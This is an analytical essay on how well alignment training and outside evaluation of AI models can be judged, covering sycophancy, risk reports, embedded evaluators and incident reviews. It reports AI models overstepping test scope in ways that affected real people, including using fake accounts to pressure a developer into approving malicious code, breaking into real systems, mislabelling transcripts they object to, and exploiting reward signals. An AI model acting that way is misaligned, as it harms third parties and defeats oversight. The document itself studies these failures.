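Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The formula for RLHF's ideal solution shows how such changes could do harm together. The earlier invented model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, with β at 2. If the main reward favours corrections by 0.5, training lowers agreement to about 14%. Now suppose that each of two changes shifts the reward by 0.3 toward agreement.

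- With either change alone, corrections still earn 0.2 more, and agreement falls to about 22%.
- With both changes, agreeing answers earn 0.1 more, and agreement rises to about 34%.

A developer who tested the changes one at a time would find that both versions were less sycophantic than the model they started from.

It is unclear whether something like this happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Lambert suspects that the model learned to exploit the reward based on thumbs ratings, but he was reasoning from OpenAI's public account. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model, each leaving out one change, and compare them on a test of sycophancy, but its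 account describes no such experiment.

### Sycophancy tests after the rollback

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let volunteers try some models early, and to treat personality, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" in its specification, and that strong evaluations need to back those goals.

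Later tests by outsiders suggest that the wider problem persists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found high rates of inappropriate agreement in some deployed models. *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026) describes a test of how ChatGPT handles psychotic beliefs. When a prompt claimed that a "cosmic council" had appointed the user, the reply used words such as "profound". The researchers concluded that no version they tested could reliably respond appropriately. This is only indirect evidence of sycophancy, because a model might also fail such a test by missing the signs of psychosis.

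Good scores on developers' own sycophancy tests may not settle whether an alignment technique works. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks.

### Low risk and unproven training

Outside reviewers can agree that a model's risk is low without attributing this mainly to its alignment training. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards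 or alignment training.

The outside reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A simple formula shows how the conclusion can be right while the training remains unproven:

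risk = chance that the model is misaligned × chance that it could then do serious harm × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

The next table uses invented numbers for two very different situations.

| Situation | Misaligned | Able to do serious harm | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if ability rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training worked | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
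| Alignment training failed | 50% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.01% | 5% |

The risk starts out the same in both situations, so we can't tell from the low risk whether the training worked. Once a more capable model arrives, the risk in the second situation is a hundred times higher. Someone who cites METR's agreement as support for Anthropic's alignment training is crediting the training with a low risk that comes from the models' limited capabilities.

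Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the specific training the models received, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. The argument from the specific training is the closest to an inference from design, and Anthropic sensibly claims only that this training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment.

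But the stronger overall conclusion requires the four kinds of evidence to be fairly independent. If models often recognize tests, the alignment assessment and the reassuring experience with earlier models could both be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these admissions are part of the problem, because the company concedes objections without changing its conclusions.

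Anthropic also commented on METR's review before it came out. METR made small changes to the wording and methodology in response and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR described its review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it adds no new observations of the models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a similarly divided verdict on another part of the same document. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from AI models automating AI research were low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May 2026, METR had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's previous report did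 not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside criticism can therefore improve a developer's argument even when it does not overturn the conclusion.

### What evaluators can see inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may also come from models that a company uses internally long before release.

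In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The six METR team members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

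The terms for embedded evaluators vary a good deal. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded METR team publishes. Details of the OpenAI agreements come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the longer extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

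| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
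| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw written reasoning, and selected alignment tests and transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

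OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

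### How independent the evidence can be

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce and its staff are accepting no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. METR's *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably needs developers' money less than a small consultancy would. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

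Outside reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they review. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accounting rules would probably disqualify auditors with such ties. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

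These objections weaken a reassuring result more than a damaging one. METR's list of publications for 2026 includes two exercises in which one or two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking a developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. In each exercise, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. The developers can check each vulnerability, so it hardly matters whether the person who found it has personal ties to the company. If the researchers had found nothing, readers would have had to trust that they tried hard and had access to the right systems.

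Publication limits also mean that readers may learn what evaluators concluded without being able to judge the reasons. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

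The restrictions at OpenAI can also affect which findings become public. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can report results only for released ones. A board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which helps a good deal because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

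Embedded evaluators could produce better evidence about alignment training than almost any outsider has had. One of the claims Apollo Research will assess is that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. To test this, the evaluators will have training data, records of changes to the training, and versions of the models saved at different stages. They could compare a model's behaviour before and after a stage of training, which nobody can do with the finished product alone. But the value of that comparison will depend partly on which of these materials OpenAI decides to give them.

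### Rare failures in very large records

Even a developer with full access to its own records can miss serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

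Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic noticed this in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the omitted set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

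Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. If every run carried that same chance, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of producing an incident. A developer could run such a test, see nothing wrong and honestly report that.

Finding all four known cases again is only weak evidence that the wider search worked. By the formula used earlier for Navaie's survey, missing none of four cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 49%, and known cases may be easier to find than unknown ones. The reviewer was also a Claude model judging other Claude models. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude sometimes mislabels such transcripts when it objects to how developers will use the labels. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but using another company's model or having people review a sample would have made the check more independent.

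### Agreement on the behaviour and not on the cause

A separate incident shows how hard it is to credit good behaviour to a particular technique. In a hacking challenge, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

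Because those safeguards were off, the runs don't measure how well the safeguards work. They do refute any claim that alignment training had made the model reliably stay within the limits of its task. But they can't show whether the training helped, because nobody ran a version of Mythos 5 without alignment training on the same challenge. That version might have overstepped in 30 of the 43 runs, or in nine, as the trained model did.

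Anthropic and the institute both investigated afterwards, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic's training had improved or because the models were more aware of being evaluated. More transcripts of the same kind would not settle the question, since either cause would produce good behaviour in a test. Researchers would need to change one of the supposed causes and watch the result. They could suppress the newer models' internal representations of being tested, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or train two versions of a model that differ only in the new alignment training.
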